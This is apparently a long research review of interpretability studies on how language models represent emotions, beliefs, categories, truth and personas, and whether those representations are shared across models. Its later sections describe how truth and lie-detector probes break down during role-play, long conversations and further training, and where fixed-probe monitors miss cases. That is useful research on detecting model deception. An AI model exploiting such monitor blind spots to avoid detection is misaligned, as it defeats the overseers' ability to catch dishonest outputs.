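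The emotion codes distinguish the user's state from the Assistant's. In eight prompts where a caring reply should express a different emotion from the user's message, the emotion readings at the end of the message were almost unrelated to those at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. The readings at that marker correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the message.

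These codes are local, because they reflect the emotion relevant to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting representation of a character's emotion that stays active while the character talks about other things. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in generated dialogues where a character might hide a feeling or discuss a neutral subject. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 per cent for neutral subjects, while chance was about 7 per cent. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

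The model can still recover a character's emotional state when the text mentions the character again. In texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion grew stronger in the later layers, while that of the other person's stayed weak. A name or pronoun seems to prompt attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier in the text, much as LLaMA retrieved Bob's country. The researchers suggest that any lasting state may exist only in this retrievable form or in a nonlinear one.

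In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross criticise the study's conclusion that Claude has "functional emotions". They argue that the same human emotion produces variable patterns in the brain, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what the word means than a state of fear. Real fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they think nothing comparable happens in the model.

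The point about duration fits the failure to find a lasting state. The point about consistency is weaker, because Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over about 1,200 stories to get each of their main emotion vectors, which would hide any variation between instances. A transformer computes its attention weights from the activations, so adding an emotion vector could well change what the model attends to, but that would have to be measured. None of this affects the evidence on speakers, because even if the vectors are only knowledge about emotions, the model can use that knowledge to keep one character's state separate from another's.

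### What another character wrongly believes

Beliefs are a stricter test than emotions, because a character's belief can contradict the facts. In Metzgar's example, John tells Mary he has lost his keys, and they search the house. While Mary is outside looking in the car, John notices the keys behind the sofa. To predict what Mary does next, a reader must remember where the keys are and also that Mary doesn't know.

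A model could answer questions about a character's beliefs correctly with a shortcut, such as ignoring everything that happens after the character leaves. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues examined the models' activations and found that linear probes on attention heads could detect whether a statement was true from the point of view of a story's main character and, separately, from that of an all-knowing observer. Shifting the activations along the directions they found changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, so this information affects the output. The probes alone would have been less convincing, since they might detect only that the character had missed an event.

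In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama 3 70B works out what a character believes, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model tags each character, container and drink by its order in the story and keeps the tags for one event together. When asked what a character believes, the model uses the tags to look back and find the right drink. If the story says that one character could see the other, the model uses another tag to add the second character's actions to the first one's beliefs. This resembles the way models bind people to countries, with an extra step for who saw what.

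These results show that a model can represent a belief separately from the facts, at least in short and simple stories. They provide little evidence about kinds of agent, because all the characters are ordinary people. Metzgar similarly complains that probing studies have examined whether a belief is true or false but not how models organise minds in general. Researchers could replace Mary in the story about the keys with a dog, a household robot whose camera was off, or a coat that John carried out to the car. If a belief probe trained on people worked for the dog and the robot but not for the coat, that would suggest the model has a category of things that can have beliefs. If it worked equally well for the coat, the probe would be tracking only what was in the room when the keys turned up.

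## Are the categories graded and fuzzy, as human ones are?

A household robot is a less obvious agent than a nurse, and a stone is a less obvious tool than a hammer. People often call such categories fuzzy, a word that can mean three things. First, some members may be better examples than others, as a penguin is clearly a bird but a poor example of one. Second, some boundaries may be unclear, so that even people who know a lot about sticking plasters hesitate over whether they are clothing. Third, membership may depend on context, as when a stone counts as a tool because someone is using it as a hammer.

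A category can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own measurement. For example, legal adulthood has a sharp boundary because it begins on a particular birthday, but a 45-year-old is a more typical adult than someone who turned 18 yesterday.

| Property | In people | In activations |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse examples | Ratings of how good an example each item is | Do higher-rated items lie closer to the category's average or to its name? |
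| Unclear boundaries | Yes-or-no answers, and how often people disagree or change their minds | Does a probe trained on clear cases give intermediate readings for the disputed ones? |
| Dependence on context | The same judgement after different texts or instructions | Does an item's activation move towards the category when the text changes? |

People's inconsistency limits how well any model can match them. In the study by Durstewitz and Buehler, 125 participants chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a plant, for example a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot. When a question was repeated in the same session, they gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time. Two people's typicality ratings correlate at only about .5. If people depart from the average of a large group independently of one another, one person's ratings should correlate with that average at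 about .7 (the square root of .5), which gives a rough standard for judging a model.

Activations vary continuously, but that doesn't make a category fuzzy. In the earlier worked example, "doctor" scored higher than "nurse" on the direction from tools to persons, but doctors are not more clearly persons than nurses. A probe's probability is no better a measure of membership. Multiplying the example probe's weights and constant by 10 raises the probability for "plumber" from 0.75 to 0.99998 but leaves every word in the same category. A later layer could similarly scale a continuous reading into a nearly yes-or-no answer. To show that a category is graded, researchers must find that differences between activations follow differences in people's judgements.

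### Robins and penguins

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made this comparison with three classic sets of human ratings. Two are Rosch's, from 1973 (48 items) and 1975 (552 items). The third, by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978, has 449 items and also records how sure people were that each item belonged to its category. They tested more than 40 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 72 billion weights. They also tested BERT, a 2018 model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and the fixed word vectors of word2vec and GloVe.

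For each model, they used both the vector (list of numbers) it looks up for a word and the activations each layer computes for that word in a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then divided the items into as many groups as people use, with k-means, which looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the looked-up vectors averaged about 0.45 and the best layers about 0.55.

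Shani and colleagues conclude that models broadly capture human category boundaries. But in a table in their appendix, no score for the looked-up vectors is above 0.3, and all of those for Llama 3.1 70B are below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. K-means also puts every item in exactly one group, so even a perfect score would not show whether a boundary is unclear.

To measure typicality, they calculated the cosine similarity between the vector for each item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category's name, such as "bird", and then correlated these similarities with people's ratings. The table gives the correlations for the two larger datasets. The last two columns use the layer that grouped the items best.

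| Model | Looked-up vectors, 1975 | Looked-up vectors, 1978 | Best grouping layer, 1975 | Best grouping layer, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.35 | – | – |
| BERT large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.10 |

All of these are well below .7, and the large modern models do worst. Translating the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian didn't help.

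The success of word2vec suggests that the method is part of the problem. If simple word statistics contain a fair amount of information about typicality, a model trained on trillions of words surely had access to it too. Word2vec learns only its vectors, whereas a transformer's looked-up vectors only have to be useful to the layers above. The comparison with the category's name is also awkward in context, because the researchers put the names into the same sentence template as the items, which produces "This is a furniture." It is also unclear what they compared, since the captions of their tables refer to the centre of a group instead of its name. The captions also say that higher human scores mean less typical, so a positive correlation indicates agreement only if the researchers reversed the scale first.

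Models' answers match people's ratings better. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings agreed with human ones at .60 to .64. Some published ratings may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but the result still makes it doubtful that modern models lack information about typicality.

### Do models compress more than people?

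Shani and colleagues explain the weak correlations by a difference in priorities. In their view, models compress information as efficiently as they can, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. They score a division of the items X into groups C by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2$$

$$I(X;C) = \log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c} |c| \log_2 |c|$$

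Here |X| is the number of items and |c| is the number in group c. I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. It is low when the groups are few and large, so a low value means strong compression. The other term, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector e and the average of its group. It measures how much meaning the grouping loses. β sets how much the distortion counts toward the total, and a lower total is better.

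Suppose four animals have one-number vectors, with invented values: robin 0, penguin 3, tuna 4 and trout 5. Dividing them into birds and fish gives I = 2 − (2 + 2)/4 = 1. Robin and penguin are each 1.5 from their average, and tuna and trout are each 0.5 from theirs, so the distortion is (2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 1.25.

| Grouping | I(X;C) | Distortion | Total with β = 1 | Total if every vector is halved |
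|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Robin and penguin; tuna and trout | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| Robin; penguin, tuna and trout | 0.81 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
| Each alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

K-means would produce the third grouping, which puts the penguin with the fish but has a lower, and therefore better, total than the human one. Shani and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where k-means groups had lower totals than human categories for every number of groups they tried.

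This is weak evidence that models and people have different priorities. K-means is designed to minimize distortion, so its groups would have less distortion than the human categories in almost any set of vectors, including random ones. People's categories don't come with vectors, so researchers can only calculate their distortion in a space produced by some other method. The total also depends on the scale of the vectors. In the last column, halving every number makes it best to put all four animals together, though their relative distances haven't changed.

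Shani and colleagues also compared the totals of 13 chat models with their scores on a test of general knowledge and found no significant relationship. They take this as a sign that efficient compression isn't what makes a model capable. The idea that people's categories are inefficient because they serve flexible reasoning is still a conjecture.

### The same model with more context

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got much closer to human judgements with Llama 3 70B, one of the models that did badly on typicality. They gave the model example descriptions of things, each paired with the matching word, then a new description followed by an arrow. They recorded the activation in the second-to-last layer at the arrow, just before the model produced a word. With 24 examples, it produced the right word 89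 per cent of the time.

Similarities between these activations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for 999 word pairs, compared with 0.46 for a set of fixed word vectors. When Xu and colleagues assigned each of 962 objects to the category whose other members had the nearest average activation, 91 per cent of the assignments were correct. Comparing each object with individual members gave similar results, so the results don't support prototype theories over exemplar theories.

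Xu and colleagues then studied ratings that depend on context. People had rated the members of a category on a feature, such as animals by size or danger, for 52 combinations of category and feature. For each combination, the researchers put two extreme examples in the prompt, such as an ant and a whale for size, and subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction. With invented activations of (1, 2) for the ant and (9, 8) for the whale, the difference is (8, 6), which has length 10. The ant scores 2 when projected onto this direction, the whale scores 12, and a horse at (6, 5) scores 7.8, which is 58 per cent of the way from the ant to the whale.

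The median correlation between the order along these directions and the human ratings was 0.82, and the correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. The weakest result was for clothing rated by age. A cheetah can rank near the top for speed and in the middle for size, so one fixed list of typical animals could not produce this pattern.

These results mostly concern different questions from those of Shani and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. The whale ranks highest for size but is not the most typical animal. Ratings of danger are closer to typicality in a category that serves a purpose, such as "animals to keep away from", where the best example is the most dangerous animal. The 52 scales therefore support the claim about context but provide little evidence about whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

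The results on sorting aren't comparable either. K-means finds the groups without labels, while Xu and colleagues used the correct category of every other object. They also left out objects that belong to more than one category, which removes many cases where the boundary might be unclear. And a definition often names the broader category, so the model may have processed the word "bird" in the description of a robin just before the researchers took the activation.

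The obvious test is to predict Rosch's typicality ratings from the activation at the arrow, using descriptions of a robin, a penguin and a bird. Neither study did this. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) comes closest, with actions in ten moral categories, such as fairness and cheating. Across 23 models, the correlation between human typicality ratings and the closeness of an action's activation to its category's prototype averaged only 0.37 at the best layer and never exceeded 0.55. The researchers built each prototype from the most typical actions, which would inflate the correlation if they also included those actions when calculating it. By this measure, the activations reflect typicality, but they match human ratings much less closely than one person's ratings match a group's.

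### Neurons and fixed vectors

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, provide more direct evidence that the choice of measurement matters. They had a language model write 400 sentences about each of many concepts, then searched the Pythia models for "expert" neurons, whose activity separated a concept's sentences from 1,000 sentences about other things. They measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their experts. If "dog" has 10 experts, "cat" has 8 and they share 6, there are 12 different experts in total, so the overlap is 6/12, or 0.5.

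In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, this overlap correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words, compared with 0.84 for agreement between people. For the activations of single words in the last layer, the correlation was at most 0.25 in any of the models. How closely a network matches human ratings therefore depends heavily on which measure is used. Some of the overlap may come from things that occur together, because sentences about a beach tend to mention sand, and a neuron that responds to sand would then count as an expert on both.

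The method also shows how graded similarity can arise from yes-or-no parts. Each neuron either counts as an expert on a concept or doesn't, yet the overlaps take many values between 0 and 1. Replacing the yes-or-no cut-off with each neuron's exact score as a classifier gave very similar correlations.

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested category membership but not typicality. Of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 per cent were also experts on "animal". Across ten such groups, the figure ranged from 32 to 76 per cent, compared with less than 15 per cent in their control groupings. Occupations, the closest of the ten groups to a category of persons, had the lowest figure, perhaps because an occupation is strictly a job and not the person who does it. Counting how many of the experts on "bird" respond to robins and how many to penguins would test typicality.

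### Which kind of glass comes to mind?

Most of this work concerns broad categories in English. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. They measured how readily each answer came to mind by how many people gave it and how early. They had not published these answers, so the models could not have learned them in training.

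When eight language models did the same task, they agreed with people on the most available example for at most 25 per cent of the things. Some of their examples didn't exist, such as "red California fir", which Llama 3.1 70B made by extending real names of firs. Llama also listed dressers for toys and for stationery, which resemble the categories that people make up for a purpose.

Pedrotti and colleagues also tested typicality without asking the models to write anything. For example, they compared a sentence saying that a tumbler made of glass is a type of drinking glass with one saying the same of a shot glass. They counted a model as correct if it gave the more available example the lower average surprisal. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 70 per cent correct when the two examples differed greatly in availability and 59 per cent when they differed little. Chance was 50 per cent. The trend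 suggests some sensitivity to how people's categories are organised. But common phrases tend both to have low surprisal and to come readily to mind, so word frequency could explain much of the trend.

### Cases that people disagree about

None of these studies tests whether models' categories have unclear boundaries. Shani and colleagues had suitable data from McCloskey and Glucksberg, who recorded how certain people were that each item belonged to its category, but analysed only the typicality ratings. Typicality and certainty can differ, since people can be sure that a penguin is a bird and still rate it as an atypical one.

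*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) makes the right kind of comparison, between a model's activations and people's judgments, but for events instead of objects. It uses directions in the activations that separate events by how possible they are. A logistic regression used the positions of event descriptions along these directions in Gemma 2 9B to predict what share of people would call each event possible. It predicted this better than a regression based on the probabilities the model gave to the sentences. The activations therefore contain information about which events people disagree on. Because the researchers fitted the regression to people's answers, this doesn't establish that the model itself treats those events as borderline.

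Asking a model the same question a hundred times may not reveal disagreement in the way that asking a hundred people does. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared the first words that 100 people gave in response to a cue with those from 100 runs of each of three models. For "beach", people gave 30 different words, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave 4 and Qwen answered "sand" every time. If a model says in every run that a plaster is clothing, that may only reflect how little its answers vary in general.

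### Borderline persons, agents and tools

There is a little evidence about tools. Rosch's 1975 categories included carpenters' tools, but Shani and colleagues' tables give a single correlation for all ten categories, so they don't show whether tools differ from birds or furniture. The Italian study covered kitchen items and stationery. When the models had to name the category for a list of examples, they were nearly perfect on kitchen items and poor on stationery, although people use both by hand. Neither result shows how a model treats a knife or a ladder, which people might or might not call a tool.

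There is even less evidence about persons and agents. The scales that Xu and colleagues used include animals, but they measure how big or dangerous an animal is, not how clearly it is an agent. The stories about the peanut in love are relevant only to the claim about context, since they show that context can change what a model predicts for an unlikely character. No study described here has compared activations with people's judgements of whether a robot, a ghost, a chimpanzee or a corporation is an agent or a person.

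Comparing a model's gradation with people's would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a probe on clear cases such as nurses and spanners, apply it to disputed ones, and check whether it ranks them in the same order as the share of people who call each one a person. Only the order would matter, because the scale of a probe is arbitrary. Steering could then test whether the model uses the gradation. If it does, a smaller push towards "person" should be needed to change what the model writes about a robot than what it writes about a hammer.

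People can disagree about a case, such as whether a fetus is a person, without any of them being unsure. A model trained on text from both sides might give an intermediate reading that matches no individual's view. To interpret the results, researchers would therefore have to ask people how certain they are as well as what they think, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with their 449 items.

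## Do the categories hold across contexts and across models?

Comparing a probe's readings with people's judgements makes sense only if the probe measures the same thing in every text. Ratings of animals by size or danger depended on the prompt, and an item might also switch to the opposite side of a direction during a conversation. The best evidence for such switches concerns truth and ethics, not persons or tools.

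### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions on basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "Yes". They attached both answers to every question, recorded the activation at the answer, and fitted a logistic regression probe on 90 per cent of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They fitted another probe on questions about ethics.

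To follow a probe through a conversation, they calculated a margin score for a set of questions:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\,\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\,\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's weighted sum, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The scores and the second question in the example below are invented, and "No" counts as the factual answer to both questions. Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.

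| Question | "No" before | "Yes" before | Difference | "No" after | "Yes" after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | 2 | −3 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Do you feel pain? | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Margin | | | 7 | | | −4 |

A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe scores the wrong answers higher than the right ones. If a conversation lowers the scores of both answers to a question by the same amount, the margin doesn't change.

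In a warm-up experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. In the scripted replies, the model denies that it is opposite day and then answers two easy questions incorrectly. When this text preceded the test questions, the margins for science and ethics both became negative. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal. Gemma's own accuracy on the science questions also fell from 99 per cent to 12 per cent. The probe may therefore have measured which answer fit the context, which is usually the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day text, so that it had to identify the true answer in either case.

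### Replayed conversations

They then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not taken part in, formatted as if it had. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general science stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. After the conversation about consciousness, the probe tended to score claims of experience as more factual than denials. Some people would dispute which answers are true, but the chakras conversation gave the same result with less ambiguous questions.

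Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99% correct | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

The margin reversed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself rather than using someone else's. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion-weight version, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

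Fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. In two further tests, the user asked for a science fiction story and the scripted reply provided one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the tested model, changed it somewhat more.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering. In the activations just before the answer, they found a direction that predicted whether "Yes" would be correct, and they pushed the activations along it. Without a preceding conversation, this made Gemma answer "Yes" more often to every question. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. This direction came from a different position in the text than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't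 show whether the factuality direction affects what the model writes.

### Did the facts move, or did the probe measure something else?

If the probe measures what the current speaker believes, it would pass the opposite-day control, because a person playing opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse. It would still reverse in the chakras conversation, where the speaker believes what she says, and it would swing back and forth during the argument. Its readings on general science would stay the same, because a believer in chakras can still think that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. So we can't tell from the stability of general facts whether the model's representation of truth changed or the probe never measured truth.

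Other probes for truth have measured something else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes while models played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the simplest test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had. In a harder test, both answers came after the character's instructions. In another, the true answer broke the instructions and the false one followed them. For example, the instructions required square brackets, but the correct sum appeared in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones.

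The table gives some of their results for Gemma 3 27B, the model Lampinen and colleagues used. As in the earlier probe tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts following instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
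| A follow-up question about whether the answer was a lie | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The last row is a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to separate truth from obedience and from how likely an answer is. Its success suggests that Gemma still represents what its default character would count as true while it plays someone else. The probe's weakest result for Gemma, 0.69, was for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, so this character can affect claims about what is alive as well as historical or scientific claims.

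Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found stability. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and applied a truth probe to claims the figures would have accepted, for instance that an ether carries light. The model spoke convincingly in character, but the probe still classified most of the claims as false. The results were similar when the researchers moved the claims from the user's part of the conversation to the model's, so placement does not seem to explain the difference from Gemma.

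It is therefore more likely that the probe in the replayed conversations followed the speaker's position than that Gemma lost track of the facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because von Klinski and colleagues used single questions that the default assistant consistently got right, whereas Gemma got 14 to 22 per cent of the questions about consciousness and chakras wrong before the conversations began. A long conversation may have more influence on facts that a model represents weakly. Running the new probe on the replayed conversations would help settle this, since both studies used the same model.

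Speaker and topic may not explain all the movement either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reported that even irrelevant context could shift sentences considerably along truth directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites other researchers' proposal that models have a range of truth directions, some general and others specific to a subject. If so, a probe trained on science might be a poor guide to claims about consciousness from the start.

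### From facts to agents

None of these experiments tests a direction for persons, agents or tools. A similar test would involve training a probe on nurses and spanners, then applying it to a peanut before and after a conversation in which the peanut is a character. The margin would be the reading for the peanut minus the reading for an ordinary object. If the margin rose while the readings for nurses and spanners stayed the same, the change wouldn't necessarily be an error, because the peanut does have a mind within the story.

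The closest test concerns which character a model is playing. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion weights 30 characters to play in 15-turn conversations. The characters differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject. They read the activation just before the model replied and used all the turns together to find ten directions that distinguished the characters. The share of the activation that lay along these directions varied by at most 0.7 percentage points over a conversation.

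The characters can move closer together even when activations keep the same total strength along the ten directions. Before the experiment, Sun and colleagues set a limit of 0.03 on how much the ability to tell the characters apart within these directions could change, and two of the three models exceeded it. The directions came from all 15 turns, so the result also doesn't show how well a probe fitted only on the opening turn would work later. Telling a formal doctor from a cheerful cook is also a different task from telling a person from a thing.

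Models differ in how they take on a character over time. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), characters in Gemma 3 4B keep a core of features associated with the default Assistant and add features for immersion in a role. Gemma enters this immersive state immediately, while Llama drifts into it over several turns. The persona drift that Lu and colleagues measured may therefore depend on the model as well as on what the user writes.

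An agent's identity can also change without any obvious sign in the conversation. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a personal assistant called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault removed Paul's description from the model's standing instructions after the first turn of a session, although the later conversation remained visible. Without the description, 37 of 40 test sessions went wrong, for example by treating Paul as somebody else. None of the 20 sessions with the description did. Some of the faulty sessions seemed to return to normal after the user objected, but when asked who the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 still answered mainly as Paul. Fraile Navarro didn't read any activations, so his experiment doesn't show what had changed inside the model.

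### Would different models learn the same categories?

If categories reflect something about the world, separately trained models might learn the same ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for this since 2021, and calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. He starts from the idea that most details of a thing have no effect far away from it. A walker's destination, for example, is much more useful than the position of her left foot for predicting where she will be in an hour. Wentworth expects a wide range of learners, including people, to arrive at the same compact summaries of the information that does matter at a distance. "Agent" would be a natural candidate for such a summary, because an agent's goal summarises many separate movements.

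Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that larger and better models converge on one representation of the world's statistical structure, whether they learn from text or from images. The hypothesis is about the whole layout of a model's representations, so evidence for it would support Wentworth only indirectly. Two models could have similar layouts overall and still differ on a particular category.

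A common way to measure the similarity of two models is to compare each item's nearest neighbours in both. If the three words nearest to "nurse" are "doctor", "teacher" and "farmer" in one model and "doctor", "teacher" and "glazier" in the other, the overlap is two thirds. The score is the average overlap across many items.

The evidence for some shared structure is substantial. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review experiments that matched models of images with models of language by comparing the relations within each. One experiment, which used no paired examples, assigned 51 per cent of images to the correct one of ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. A method that only distinguished animals from vehicles, and guessed within each group, would get about 20 per cent right, so the models must share some finer distinctions too. *Representation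 Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what models are converging towards.

Whether similarity grows with model size is less clear. Researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, while two 80-layer models offer 6,400, so the larger models have many more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared real scores with scores for shuffled items, where any similarity must be due to chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth in measures of the whole layout but left the growth in neighbour overlap.

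Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only locally, on which items are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the growth in global measures may have vanished because their correction was applied to a maximum over layers. If so, global convergence remains an open question.

Another reason for caution is that untrained models can look more alike than trained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models using CKA, which measures how similar their whole layouts are, with 1 a perfect match. Randomly initialised models scored 0.86 and trained ones 0.61. A high score can therefore come from processing the same words with the same design, as can the autoencoder features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Trained models may still share something they have learned, because training could replace much of the similarity that comes from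 the design with a smaller amount that comes from the data.

Shared training text could explain much of the remaining agreement between models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one. One would expect this if models mostly learn which words occur together. Nava and Wyart's result also fits this explanation, since simple word vectors formed a tree of categories from word counts alone. Two models trained on similar web pages may both represent nurses as similar to doctors because those pages share the same writing habits.

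Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but reject the idea that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. It could also come from the methods used to train the models, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly separates the modest claim that models learn the same statistics from the claim that they recover reality itself. The modest claim is enough to explain why models often group things as people do, but it gives less reason to expect the same categories in a network trained on very different data.

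### What similarity scores leave out

Neighbour overlap can be perfect while two models disagree about a major category. Suppose that each model places six words along a line:

| Model | nurse | doctor | dog | wolf | spanner | pliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 5 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 100 per cent. But a boundary at 8 separates living beings from tools in A, while no single boundary does so in B, because the tools lie between the people and the animals. Counting more neighbours would reveal the difference in this example, but in a list of thousands of words the same problem can arise between larger groups.

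Measures based on overall distances can also miss shared categories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues identified the 30 played characters with a score of 0.97 using a linear probe, but only 0.77 by finding activations with a similar direction. The gap was about the same in their other two models. Two models might therefore both separate persons from tools but still get a low similarity score because they differ in other ways.

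A similarity score also doesn't show how networks use their representations. Model stitching comes closer to testing this. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a simple learned map, and check whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. To apply it to persons and tools, researchers could transfer only the part of an activation that distinguishes the two and check whether the second model then gives "sighed" a higher probability than "rusted".

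Comparisons between models have given mixed results for agents. In the role spaces of three models, the dimension for how much a character resembles the Assistant matched closely, but the other dimensions matched less closely. Animacy circuits transferred to names much better in Llama and Gemma than in Qwen and GPT-2.

### Monitoring with a fixed probe

Developers can run a probe on every reply with little extra compute and raise an alarm when the reading crosses a threshold, but further training can break such a monitor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes fitted to a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps. The information was still in the activations but encoded differently, since a linear map with a constant shift restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting the map required activations from both versions of the model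 for the same inputs, but no new labels.

How far a direction turns depends on the kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to embody a historical character, using a method in which the models also wrote about themselves in character. The cosine between the old and new truth directions averaged 0.40, compared with 0.82 after simpler training on in-character answers. A probe used as a monitor therefore needs recalibrating after each round of training, and testing it on one kind of fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it will work after another.

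Recalibrating the probe after training doesn't solve the problem of long conversations, because the readings for one topic reverse while the weights stay the same. Checking the probe on general facts would give false reassurance, since Lampinen and colleagues found that those readings held up while the readings for the topic failed. In the consciousness conversation, the readings for all answers also shifted somewhat towards "non-factual". This shift doesn't show up in the margin, but it could set off false alarms in a monitor with a fixed threshold.

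A probe can also pass the known tests and fail a new one. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe for whether the last answer was a lie scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confusions, but 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions. Some developers use a probe that needs little compute only as a filter, passing suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more. This limits the harm from false alarms, but the classifier never receives the cases that the probe misses.

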